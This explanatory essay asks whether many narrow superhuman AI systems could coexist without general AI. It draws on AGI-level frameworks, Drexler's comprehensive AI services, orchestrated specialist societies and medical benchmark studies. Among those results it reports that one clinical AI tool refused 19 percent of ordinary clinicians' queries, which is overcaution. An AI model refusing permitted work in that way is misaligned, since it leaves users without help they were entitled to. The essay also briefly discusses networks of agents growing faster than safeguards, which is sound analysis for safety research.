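# Many narrow superintelligent AI systems: whether they could coexist without general AI, and what they would do to advice, work and the professions

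## What narrow superintelligence is and what the question asks

A narrow superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in one domain and was not built to work outside it. A domain is a field of tasks with its own standards of success, such as chess, tax law or medical diagnosis. A few such systems have existed for years. Stockfish, a program that only plays chess, beats every human player. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and it does this better than any scientist can.

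General AI, by contrast, is a single system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks and can learn new ones. Much of the debate about the future of AI is about when it will arrive and what it will do. But we could also have a future in which separate AI systems surpass people in medicine, law, finance and many other fields, people take advice from all of them, and no single system is superhuman across the board. Whether such a world could last, and what it would be like to live and work in, depends a good deal on what "narrow" and "superhuman" mean.

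### Performance and generality

The word "superintelligence" covers both how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) separated the two in a grid in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for general AI. The grid's rows measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in it. The columns distinguish narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

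| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
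| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish | None |

Narrow superintelligence is the bottom-left cell of this table. The cell to its right, superhuman and general, is what most writers mean by artificial superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also treats generality as a requirement, and excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo because each excels in a single domain. The entries in the right-hand column are three years old, and general-purpose models (present-day models trained on broad data and used in many domains) have improved enormously since. *From AGI to ASI* describes the models of mid-2026 as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to count as AGI.

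*A Definition of AGI* (2025) quantifies the gap between the two scales by scoring a system on ten components of human cognition, each worth 10 percent of the total. A system that was flawless at mathematics but had no other ability would score 10 percent.

"Superhuman" means better than humans, who may themselves be bad at the task. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play far better are not hard to write. Similarly, in a field where even the best humans do badly, an AI system could give better advice than any of them and still be wrong much of the time.

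The narrow column also groups together systems of very different breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that the grid treats generality as binary. AlphaFold performs one task, whereas medicine contains thousands, from reading scans to telling a patient that treatment has failed. A system that was superhuman at all of them would be far broader than anything now in the superhuman narrow cell, but the grid would put it there too. Chess engines and AlphaFold are good evidence that machines can surpass everyone at a single task with a clear measure of success, but much weaker evidence that a machine can do the same across a whole profession.

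There is also no agreed way to check. Morris and colleagues offered no test to go with their grid, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on it, finds that existing benchmarks miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Users may also get less out of a system than it is capable of. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert but added that it might only be Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A client who did not know what to ask a superhuman AI lawyer would have the same problem.

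### Competence, learning and knowledge

The grid does not resolve two other confusions. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that standard definitions of superintelligence confuse competence with the capacity to learn. These definitions descend from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s imagined a machine defined by its competence, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, but an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Drexler gives the example of an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug, and so learns nothing more but can still produce brilliant solutions.

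This separation is routine in software, though in humans it takes an accident. Each released version of an AI system can be fixed, performing its task without learning from it, while its developers pool the experience of many copies and train an improved version to replace it. A specialist system can therefore be superhuman even if it no longer learns. Judging whether a system is narrow requires knowing whether it can learn a new domain by itself, as well as what it can do today. Drexler goes further and defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which may belong to a whole development process rather than to any single product. A world of narrow systems would still need someone or something to keep making them.

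Drexler also distinguishes a narrow task from narrow knowledge. His example is machine translation. The task is narrow, since the system only turns text in one language into text in another. But a system that translates novels, chemistry textbooks and football reports does better the more it knows about motives, molecules and football. Early neural systems showed some of this breadth. Google trained one on twelve language pairs at once, and researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal representations across languages. On Drexler's account, such a system could come to know nearly everything about the world while its task remained translation.

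So nobody can tell whether a system is narrow from what it knows. A system that advises on divorce law needs to know about house prices and small children, and it would give worse advice if its developer withheld that knowledge to keep it narrow. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation in this respect. Personal advice probably fits less well, because advising someone on how to live with an illness, unlike translating a text, has no obvious end.

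### One person and five advisers

In one hypothetical case, a sixty-year-old woman with diabetic kidney disease owns a shop with her brother. Her health adviser, a specialist AI system, recommends that she work fewer hours and prepare for dialysis. Her money adviser works out what the shop, her pension and her insurance would yield under each plan. Her law adviser reads the partnership agreement and explains what happens if one partner stops working. A family counselling system suggests how to tell her brother. She asks a fifth system whether it would be wrong to sell her half to a stranger when her brother has counted on keeping the business in the family. Each system gives better advice in its own domain than any living person could, and she makes the decisions.

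The scene is hypothetical. In December 2026 she could put all five questions to one general-purpose model.

The definition of narrow superintelligence also fits some of these advisers better than others. Blood tests and tax bills show fairly soon whether advice on health or money was sound. For the moral question, it is hard to say what outperforming the best humans would mean, because people do not agree on who the best humans are, so there is no agreed ranking from which to calculate a percentile. Family counselling falls somewhere in between.

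Much of the difficulty in her case comes from how the domains affect one another. The date of dialysis limits her hours, her hours change what the shop earns, and the earnings change the price a buyer will pay. Each of these links requires a handoff, in which one specialist system passes a problem to another. This takes extra work and loses information.

### Three arrangements that look alike

If the specialists are unconnected, the woman passes information between them herself, and only she sees the whole problem. She tells the money adviser what the health adviser recommended, in her own words, and leaves out whatever she did not understand or did not think relevant.

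An orchestrator would take over that job by splitting a request into parts, sending them to specialist systems and combining the answers. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design in detail and calls it a society of domain-specific superintelligences. A small language model at the front reads the request, asks for clarification if it is vague, and decides which specialists to call and in what order. For diabetic kidney disease, it might call systems for diabetes, kidney medicine, heart disease, drugs and clinical guidelines, and the drug system might have to wait for a kidney assessment before checking whether a medicine is safe. The specialists can also question one another. A final stage compares their answers, checks them against guidelines and known drug conflicts, and refers the case to a human expert when uncertainty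 is high. Belova and colleagues think this coordination is necessary because specialists that simply exchanged messages in ordinary language would duplicate work, start from inconsistent assumptions and leave conflicts unresolved.

A single general-purpose model could also play all five roles. A company could give it five names and five sets of instructions, and the woman might not be able to tell it from five separate specialists. But one blind spot in the model could cause all five advisers to make mistakes at once, a risk that Belova and colleagues raise as an objection to large general models. And only instructions would confine each adviser to its role, since the model behind the health adviser could also draft a partnership agreement competently.

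Orchestrated specialists are hard to classify. No member is general, yet together they might manage nearly any task, which can be called aggregate generality. Belova and colleagues expect their society of specialists to approach the breadth of AGI as it gains members, and they argue that this would make a single all-knowing model redundant. If general AI has to be a single system, such a society does not qualify. But someone who can type any request into one box and get an expert answer could fairly say they see no difference. The design also includes one general-purpose part, the model at the front, which Belova and colleagues describe as lightweight but general.

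### From tool AI to domain-specific superintelligence

These proposals date back about fifteen years. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky expanded on the idea in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to accept or ignore it. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and presents the calculation to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

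"Tool" and "narrow" describe different properties of an AI system, though they are easily confused. Karnofsky defended a "tool-AGI", a fully general system that only shows its results. A fully self-driving car, by contrast, acts on the world whenever it drives, but Morris and colleagues would class it as narrow AI at the Virtuoso or Superhuman level.

Drexler's model, comprehensive AI services, replaces the single general tool with a large collection of services. In this model, AI systems are products of research and development that perform tasks. As developers automate more tasks, including those of AI research, the collection could come to do everything a general AI could. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* and given a year before the report, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in AGI. He pointed to AlphaZero, superintelligent at Go,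 as one piece of superintelligence that had already arrived, and he argued that the whole collection need not behave as an agent. He meant the model partly as a description of how AI was then developing, but that description is now dated because the leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models.

Two proposals from early 2026 argue for specialisation against that trend, but they are less similar than they sound. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even humans are not general. They want the field to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. In Drexler's terms, this is a claim about learning. A single system that could do this would be very close to general AI, despite the different name.

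Belova and colleagues come much closer to the imagined world. Their systems make recommendations within bounded domains, and a person makes the final decision and takes responsibility for it. The design is still largely a proposal, and its inventors have applied for patents on some of its building blocks. Belova and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, as a working example. One agent searches the literature for hypotheses, another plans recipes and a third runs the robot arms. The laboratory made 36 target compounds in 17 days. But all three agents work in materials science, so the example provides little evidence about handoffs between fields such as medicine and law.

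### What "stable" could mean

Someone who asks whether a world of narrow systems would be stable may have any of three questions in mind.

One question is whether specialist systems can compete with general ones on quality, price and convenience. Test results and buying habits help answer it. If a general model gave medical advice as good as a specialist system's and also did tax returns, few people would pay for both.

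Another question is whether general ability could emerge without anyone setting out to build it, for instance from an orchestrator that keeps adding specialists, or from systems that develop other systems. The answer depends on how the specialists work and how people connect them, which sales figures don't show.

The remaining question is whether many superhuman specialist systems could coexist without serious harm. Morris and colleagues expect the risks of narrow AI to come mostly from human actions, such as misuse, and they place the most serious risks at the top two levels of general AI. But they assess systems one at a time, which leaves open what happens when thousands of them act on the same markets, hospitals and courts.

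Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Specialists might beat general models on every measure, but a successful orchestrator could still combine them into a general system within a few years. Specialists that perform worse than general models might survive because the law protects them. And even if AI systems reliably stayed narrow, they could do a great deal of damage to one another and to their users.

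General-purpose models are in wide use in December 2026, so a purely narrow world would now require either a reversal, in which people and firms give up general-purpose models because specialists serve them better, or a restriction, in which governments or developers stop anyone from building or offering them. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for restriction, with the aim of preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence. Its proposal is not purely narrow, because the "tool AI" it recommends combines narrow systems with general-purpose AI of roughly average human ability, under guaranteed human control.

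## Whether specialist systems can outperform general ones

The most direct comparisons between specialist and general-purpose systems come from medicine, where two studies from June 2026 reached opposite results. The studies used questions from different sources, which may explain part of the difference.

### The case for concentration

Drexler points out that the superhuman abilities already in the world belong to organisations, which divide knowledge and labour among specialists. A company can design an airliner, for example, which no engineer could do alone. He expects AI development to work similarly. Developers get good performance by training a system on a defined task with feedback, and they can combine the resulting systems afterwards. Any technique that made a general agent possible would also improve the specialised systems, so he doubts the agent would add much value.

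The comparison with organisations is weaker than it looks. People specialise partly because a working life is too short to master both surgery and tax law, whereas a developer can train one model on both and copy it as often as needed.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more technical argument, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, a 1997 result that no single learning method works best on every problem. They add that a system with a fixed supply of energy will do better by using it on a few tasks than by spreading it over an endless number. Training a model on several tasks at once can also make it worse at each, because the tasks share the model's limited capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters. Researchers call this negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at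 predicting protein structures than a specialist.

These points are sound for systems with equal budgets, but real budgets differ widely. The developer of a general-purpose model sells to every industry and can spend the combined revenue on one model, while the maker of a tax-law system can sell only to people with tax problems. The theorem also covers all possible problems, but the few that people want to solve have a lot in common. Reading carefully and reasoning about cause and effect are useful in both tax law and kidney medicine, so training in one can help with the other.

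Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that a general system could match the specialist if it specialised internally, and some large models already send each input through only part of their network. If that works well enough, a customer can get the benefits of specialisation without buying a specialist product.

Goldfeder and colleagues also have to address what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain. They accept this, but they distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. As computing power grows, the designers of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but the system will still gain from working only on protein folding. AlphaZero fits this reading quite well. It reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi from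 the rules alone, and DeepMind used the same general method to train a separate specialist for each game.

### Training a specialist from a knowledge graph

Sutton's lesson applies more to the proposal by Belova and colleagues at Princeton, because it builds the structure of a domain into the training. They argue that a model that has only read medical texts may pick up the vocabulary and the facts without learning how the facts combine. Their remedy is a knowledge graph, a map of a domain made of three-part statements such as "diabetes – damages – kidneys".

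The first step is to collect a small body of good text, such as textbooks, journal articles and a company's internal documents, along with a small starter graph that shows which kinds of relation matter in the domain. A compact neural network called GraphMERT learns from both and proposes new statements, each traceable to the sentence that supports it. A larger language model helps with the wording, and a filter removes duplicates and statements that differ too much from the source.

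Software then follows paths through the graph and turns each one into an exercise with a worked chain of reasoning. In an invented example, diabetes damages the kidneys, and the kidneys clear the drug metformin from the blood. Those two links become a question about why a patient with long-standing diabetes might need a lower dose. Belova and colleagues describe a medical project in which researchers produced more than 24,000 of these exercises and used them to train a model with 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

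The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions and is rewarded for good attempts. Its reward is higher when its reasoning follows the same links in the graph as the path the question was built from, so nobody has to pay a kidney specialist to grade every step.

Belova and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model beat larger general-purpose models on ICD-Bench, a set of 3,675 questions from 15 medical fields. A model less than half as large, trained with the graph-based reward on paths of one to three links, could also answer questions with four or five links. It outscored GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions.

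These results are striking for such small models, but the test was favourable. Researchers can count the links in a question only if they can lay it out along a graph, so the hard questions had much the same form as the training exercises. Doctors' questions are usually messier. Newer general-purpose models have also replaced the two that lost. On the bitter lesson, Belova and colleagues can reply that GraphMERT extracts most of the graph automatically, so the method needs less human knowledge than it first appears. But it still needs a starter graph, and they have so far demonstrated it mainly in medicine, where terminology is unusually well organised.

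### What the clear winners have in common

Belova and colleagues treat DeepMind's game and protein systems as existing examples of domain-specific superintelligence and describe a method they share. Engineers turn the domain into an environment with definite states and actions, choose a precise objective, and give the system frequent automatic feedback on it. They then check the results against something outside the system, such as the rules of the game or a protein structure measured in a laboratory.

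A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result because the rules determine who won. There is no comparable rule for judging whether a contract was well drafted or a patient well advised. Belova and colleagues accept that many open-ended domains lack this kind of feedback, and they try to supply it with a knowledge graph. But the graph can only be used to check whether an answer follows from what the texts already contain, not whether the patient got better.

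### The dispute over medical AI

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for doctors. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from the medical literature. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer general-purpose models and a panel of doctors.

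The revised study by Vishwanath and colleagues had three tests. The first used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written marking criteria. The third used 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its in-house version of GPT. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had produced them. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores for the first two tests, and the journal's *Peer Review File* gives those for the third.

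| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenEvidence | UpToDate Expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, % correct | 94.2 | 97.4 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 88.4 |
| HealthBench, out of 100 | 88 | 79.3 | 77 | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| Real clinical queries, 1 to 4 | 3.54 | 3.62 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 3.17 |

The general-purpose models did best on every test, though Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500 on the exam. On the clinical queries, all twelve clinicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Google's AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, scored 3.27, slightly higher than either medical product. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information, but UpToDate refused to answer 19 percent of the queries.

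Vishwanath and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's low score to poor communication, since its worst rating was for clarity. Their supplementary data make this doubtful. They sorted the clinicians' comments on low-scoring answers and found 12 that said OpenEvidence had left out safety-critical information, compared with 4 for GPT, 2 for Gemini and 4 for Claude. The comments were optional, so these counts are only a rough guide.

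One reviewer called the first version circular, because an OpenAI model had graded answers to an OpenAI test on which another OpenAI model came top. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the grader with a panel of three models, but these were the same three they were testing. The reviewer also worried that the general-purpose models had seen the public test questions in training. The 100 private queries avoid both problems, and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as their main evidence.

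The researchers also had less control over the clinical tools, because they typed questions into them through a web browser but reached the general-purpose models through a programming interface. They replied that the clinical tools offered no such interface. They had also collected some of the clinical tools' answers to the two public tests in autumn 2025, several months before they queried the general-purpose models. They questioned the clinical tools again in February 2026 for the clinical queries, so the last row of the table is the fairest comparison.

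The companies criticized the study more harshly than the reviewers did. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system for their own medical AI and the company had refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study.

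Another reviewer made the more basic point that OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are large language models at their core. Their makers adapt them to medicine through further training, or a search step that fetches articles and guidelines before the model answers, but keep the details secret. The study therefore compared general-purpose models with other language models that companies had adapted, so it provides little evidence about a system designed from the start for one medical task. The adaptations might even have helped, if the clinical tools run on older or weaker models, but outsiders cannot find out.

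Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in the same month, in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. 149 physicians from 36 US states compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing the source of each answer. A system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so zero means it won as often as it lost.

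OpenEvidence scored plus 25 for accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored about minus 2 and GPT-5.5 scored minus 21. OpenEvidence's lead was largest for the quality of its sources, at 39 points. But ties were common, and in direct comparisons with Claude, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate only 38 percent of the time.

OpenEvidence emailed the surveys to 12,000 physicians and collected the data. About one in eighty completed the evaluation, for which they were paid, and roughly half of those already had an account with the company. Feng and colleagues, who have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, fixed the analysis in advance and carried it out with the systems' names hidden. OpenEvidence also won among physicians without accounts and on a set of HealthBench questions, by smaller margins. Every system scored better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one,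 and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons.

In each study, the questions came from people who already used the kind of system that won. The NYU clinicians had chosen to ask a general-purpose model, and the doctors in the other study had chosen OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use the two for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, both results could be right, and a hospital would learn more from testing the systems on its own questions than from either ranking.

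Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to measure harm instead of preference. For *First, do NOHARM*, they built a test from 100 written consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Board-certified physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. In a July 2026 revision of the paper, the team compared 20 language models with four clinical tools that search reference sources before answering.

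The clinical tools outperformed the general systems. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than four-fifths of these errors were omissions, such as a missing test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 percent of cases. AMBOSS's clinical tool had the lowest error rate, according to AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026).

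Instructions explained part of the clinical tools' lead over general-purpose models. When Wu and colleagues added a prompt that encouraged complete answers, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, though the clinical tools still led. The researchers think the clinical tools already run on carefully written instructions. So some of what a hospital pays for in a specialist product may be good prompting, which a competent user or a rival company could copy.

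None of the three studies followed patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak there was not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

### Science models and small models

Outside the clinic, *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. A typical question includes an image, such as a spectrum or a microscope picture, and the model must judge which conclusions the image does and does not support. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3 percent and the four science-specialised ones 25.0 percent. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 percent.

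Han and colleagues say that their comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training. All four specialised models also come from the Intern family, so their average partly reflects how good one developer is. It is fair to conclude that the science models available in 2026 have not caught up with the leading general-purpose ones. A specialist with the same resources might do better, but nobody has tested one on these questions.

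*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most of the medical models failed to beat several general-purpose ones. The exception was MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, which often came second. One suggested cause of the others' weaker results is forgetting, where further training on a narrow set of texts can damage abilities the model already had.

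A smaller version of MedGemma is better evidence for specialist systems. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma models beat much larger general-purpose models on tasks with medical images, and the 4-billion-parameter version costs 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. They also lost very little general ability compared with ordinary models of the same size. A clinic that reads thousands of scans a day might reasonably choose the smaller model even if it were slightly less accurate. However, MedGemma is a general-purpose model with extra medical training, so it is not really narrow.

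### Mixtures

Buyers can also combine systems. Wu and colleagues had some general-purpose models review or merge the answers of others. Teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, probably because the different models made different mistakes. But a badly arranged team could do worse than its best member, and the gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer.

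Microsoft's diagnostic system also combines specialist and general parts, although the company's talk of "medical superintelligence" suggests a narrow model. The system, presented in June 2025, coordinates general-purpose language models. A single model plays five doctors: one lists possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and the other two watch costs and check for errors. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right up to 85.5 percent of the time when it ran on OpenAI's o3. But o3 alone scored about 79 percent, so most of the performance came from the general-purpose model. Practising doctors averaged 20 percent, but they were not allowed to consult colleagues, books or the internet.

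Microsoft's result is weak evidence that specialist systems can outperform general ones, because its system has no separate specialists. Whether orchestrators could grow into general AI is a separate question.

### What a lead in accuracy is worth

A specialist can be more accurate and still not be worth having. Suppose that a specialist system is right 97 percent of the time and a general-purpose model 94 percent, that each error costs $500, and that people use the system a million times a year. All of these figures are invented for illustration. The value of the specialist's lead is

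number of uses × difference in accuracy × cost of an error.

That is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × $500, or $15 million a year. If building the specialist and handing problems to and from it costs $12 million a year, the owner makes a $3 million profit. The next version of the general-purpose model can easily eliminate this profit.

| Accuracy of the general-purpose model | Errors the specialist avoids per year | Value of the specialist | Value after $12 million in costs |
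|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 30,000 | $15 million | $3 million |
| 94.6% | 24,000 | $12 million | 0 |
| 96% | 10,000 | $5 million | –$7 million |

The specialist is still the better system in the bottom row, but it loses money. It would break even if each error cost $1,200, or if it were used 2.4 million times a year at the same total cost.

Medical exam scores have moved in this direction. In February 2026, the three general-purpose models in the *Nature Medicine* study scored between 90 and 97 percent on a sample of MedQA questions. In September, OpenEvidence announced that its new model, Darwin, had answered all 660 MedQA questions in the company's own test correctly, while three general-purpose models scored between 99.1 and 99.7 percent, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Darwin was ahead by only about two to six questions. With the invented costs above,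 even a flawless specialist would be worth only $4.5 million a year more than a rival that was right 99.1 percent of the time.

Specialist systems have less room to outperform general ones on exams than in practice. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* repeats the company's claim that Darwin scored 87.2 percent on NOHARM, which left plenty of room for improvement. A severe medical error can also cost far more than $500. Buyers need to compare both systems' accuracy on their own real cases, weighted by the harm each kind of error does, but few have these numbers.

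### Which domains favour specialists

Specialist systems benefit most when their answers can be checked easily and reliably. If a rule, a simulator or a measurement can show whether an answer is right, a developer can give the system almost unlimited practice without training it on the wide range of subjects a general-purpose model covers. This is possible for games and some scientific predictions. Where only expert opinion can settle what a good answer is, a specialist system lacks this source of practice, and even judgments about which system is better depend on which experts are asked.

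Private data can also help specialist systems. Belova and colleagues note that hospitals, law firms and engineering companies hold valuable documents that never appear on the public web. Despite its results, the *Nature Medicine* team suggests that hospitals develop their own language models from institutional data and use general-purpose ones alongside them for less sensitive tasks. A specialist system that relies only on published literature has a weaker advantage, since the makers of general-purpose models can use the same articles.

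High volume helps a specialist system by spreading the cost of building it over many uses, and a small model that runs cheaply on local equipment has a further advantage. In their replies to the reviewers, Vishwanath and colleagues accept that general-purpose models may lead partly because of the current speed of development and investment, and that specialised training could become more valuable if progress slows. While rapid progress continues, the maker of a specialist system has to keep spending to stay ahead.

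Finally, a task suits a specialist better when it requires few handoffs. A specialist could be very good at reading scans for the shop owner with diabetic kidney disease, because the image contains most of what it needs and later tests can show whether it was right. It would be poorly suited to deciding how many hours she should work, since that also depends on the shop's accounts and her brother.

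## How a general system could arise from specialist ones

A specialist system does best when a task needs few handoffs, but many of the problems that matter most to people need several. Developers therefore have a reason to connect specialist systems, and if they do it well enough, they could build a general system without setting out to.

A general system could arise from specialist ones by five main routes. Developers could connect the specialists through an orchestrator, merge them because they need the same abilities, remove the people who check their advice, use them to automate AI research, or let them act instead of only advising.

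Some of these routes mainly add breadth, the range of tasks the whole system can do. Others mainly add agency, meaning the system pursues a goal through its own actions. Either can exist without the other. An encyclopaedia has breadth without agency, while an automatic trading program has agency but works in only one market.

### Joining specialists through an orchestrator

The society of specialists that Belova and colleagues propose works in four stages. In the shop owner's case, a front-end model might first take her question, whether to sell her half of the shop, and request the date her doctors expect dialysis to start. It would then split the question into parts and decide their order. The health adviser would have to go first because its forecast limits the hours she can work, but the money and law advisers could then work at the same time. In the third stage, the advisers would exchange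 results. For example, the law adviser might find that the partnership agreement sets a lower price for a partner who leaves through illness, so the money adviser would redo its sums. The final stage would check that all the advisers used the same dialysis date and price, and refer the case to a human expert if too much remained uncertain.

Belova and colleagues want this last stage to use outside checks wherever possible, such as proof checkers for mathematics or simulations for engineering. There is no such check for whether the sale would be fair to her brother.

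The best argument for this route is that new specialists are easy to add. To add one in a rare disease, developers only need to teach the orchestrator when to call it, what to send it and how to use its answers. They don't have to retrain anything else. Belova and colleagues think this growth would make a single all-knowing model redundant, which they welcome. They also expect the society to put together new specialists on demand. That ability matters more than how many domains the society already covers if general intelligence is, as Drexler defines it, an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.

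The evidence so far is modest. Belova and colleagues cite an experiment in which sending tasks to suitable models improved performance by 1.8 to 8.2 percent. The gain is useful, but it does not show whether a set of narrow models could do nearly anything.

The same thing could happen without a designer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. The paper calls this a patchwork AGI. In its example, four agents together can produce a financial report that none could produce alone. The first receives the request and passes parts of it to the others. The second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts the figures, and the fourth runs code to analyse trends.

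Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, base their case on prices. The most capable models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates a market for specialists and for orchestrators, the software that chooses between them. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, help agents find tools and one another. While connecting agents remains expensive, the network will have few connections. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. The change could also be sudden, they say, because releasing a better orchestrator into a network of existing agents could make the whole more capable without any specialist improving. The network might not need a central orchestrator, since agents could borrow or buy skills from one another directly.

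The financial report is a weaker example now, because as of December 2026 a single general-purpose model with a search tool and a way to run code can do all four jobs. Many of today's specialised agents are also general-purpose models inside software that suits them to one kind of work. Connecting these agents shows that coordination is possible, but the models inside them were already general.

*From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, describes a similar process in which agents that are already general combine into something like a fully automated corporation. This can't show that narrow systems would combine in the same way, but one of the paper's arguments also applies to them. If AI systems become more efficient by specialising, they will have to coordinate, and a coordinated group can start to behave like a single agent. So the efficiency of specialists, which seems to favour narrow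 systems, also creates a need to connect them.

### Why joining them is hard

With *n* domains, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

The shop owner's five advisers form 10 pairs. Twenty domains form 190, and adding one more creates 20 new pairs. Twenty domains also form 1,140 groups of three, and her problem involves at least three domains.

A problem that crosses two domains needs someone who understands both. Suppose a woman who needs dialysis owns half of a business, and her partnership agreement forces a sale if a partner becomes "unable to work". A medical adviser might not know that the phrase matters, and a legal adviser might not know that some people on dialysis keep working part-time. Even if each gave excellent advice in its own domain, she might still sell her half when she didn't have to.

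Not every pair of domains matters. Drexler expects few direct links between distant fields, such as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek. But even if only one pair in five matters, 38 remain, and the domains in which people most need advice, such as health, money, law and family, are closely linked.

An orchestrator reduces the number of connections from 190 to 20, because each specialist only has to communicate with the centre. But the orchestrator now has to notice when a legal phrase bears on a medical forecast. Belova and colleagues say that the front-end model need not contain the specialists' knowledge, but in their detailed workflow they train it on a whole field, such as medicine or physics. A question that crosses medicine and law would then need another model with some grasp of both, so the part that connects the specialists has to be broad even though they can stay narrow.

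In *Comments on CAIS*, a critique of Drexler's comprehensive AI services, Richard Ngo (2019) argues that a service that could perform any task by combining other services would need a broad understanding of the world. It would probably also need very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complicated plans. Such a service would resemble a general agent much more than a translation system does.

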